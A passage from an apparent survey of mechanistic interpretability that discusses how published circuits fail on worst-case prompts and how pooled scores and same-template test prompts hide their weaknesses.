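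*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), by Niels uit de Bos and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, is about the second kind of failure. They searched for the prompts on which published circuits differ most from the full model, and found that the name and docstring circuits fail seriously on ordinary examples of the tasks. In one docstring example, the function's arguments include "header", "response" and "node", and the docstring has already described the first two. The full model gives "node" a logit of 21.3, well ahead of the runner-up at 17.2. The circuit puts "file" first at 20.1 and "node" third at 17.9.

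The word "file" comes from the corrupted prompt, which defines a different function. In another of the worst cases, the circuit replaced "names" with "image", which is also an argument of that other function. The circuit may lack components needed to rank the right word above the wrong one. Or it may be adequate on a normal run but fail when the rest of the model promotes a competing word, which would be the mixed-state problem again. Repeating the test with several corrupted prompts would help distinguish these explanations, since a missing component should cause errors with most of the prompts.

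The later-year circuit did better. On "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", one of its ten worst cases, both the circuit and the full model ranked "95" first and differed mainly in the order of the runners-up. Worst cases show how badly a circuit fails, which an average score hides, but they don't show how often it fails.

Pooled scores can also hide weaknesses in whole groups of inputs. Rai and Ganguly's six-head circuit kept 97.3% of the full model's AUROC on all jets together, but only 91% to 92% within each of three mass bands. Mass alone probably separates many top-quark jets from the others, so the pooled score partly reflects an easy distinction that is mostly absent within a band.

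New prompts from the same source may not reveal such limits. Circuits for copying words transferred well between common and rare words, but those prompts all had the same structure. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports a similar pattern for learned directions. On held-out prompts from RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about cities and other entities, the directions still had more effect than switching the whole prompt in 223 of 224 cases where this was possible. This excess often disappeared when the new prompts used a different construction or template, although it remained with new templates in the name task.
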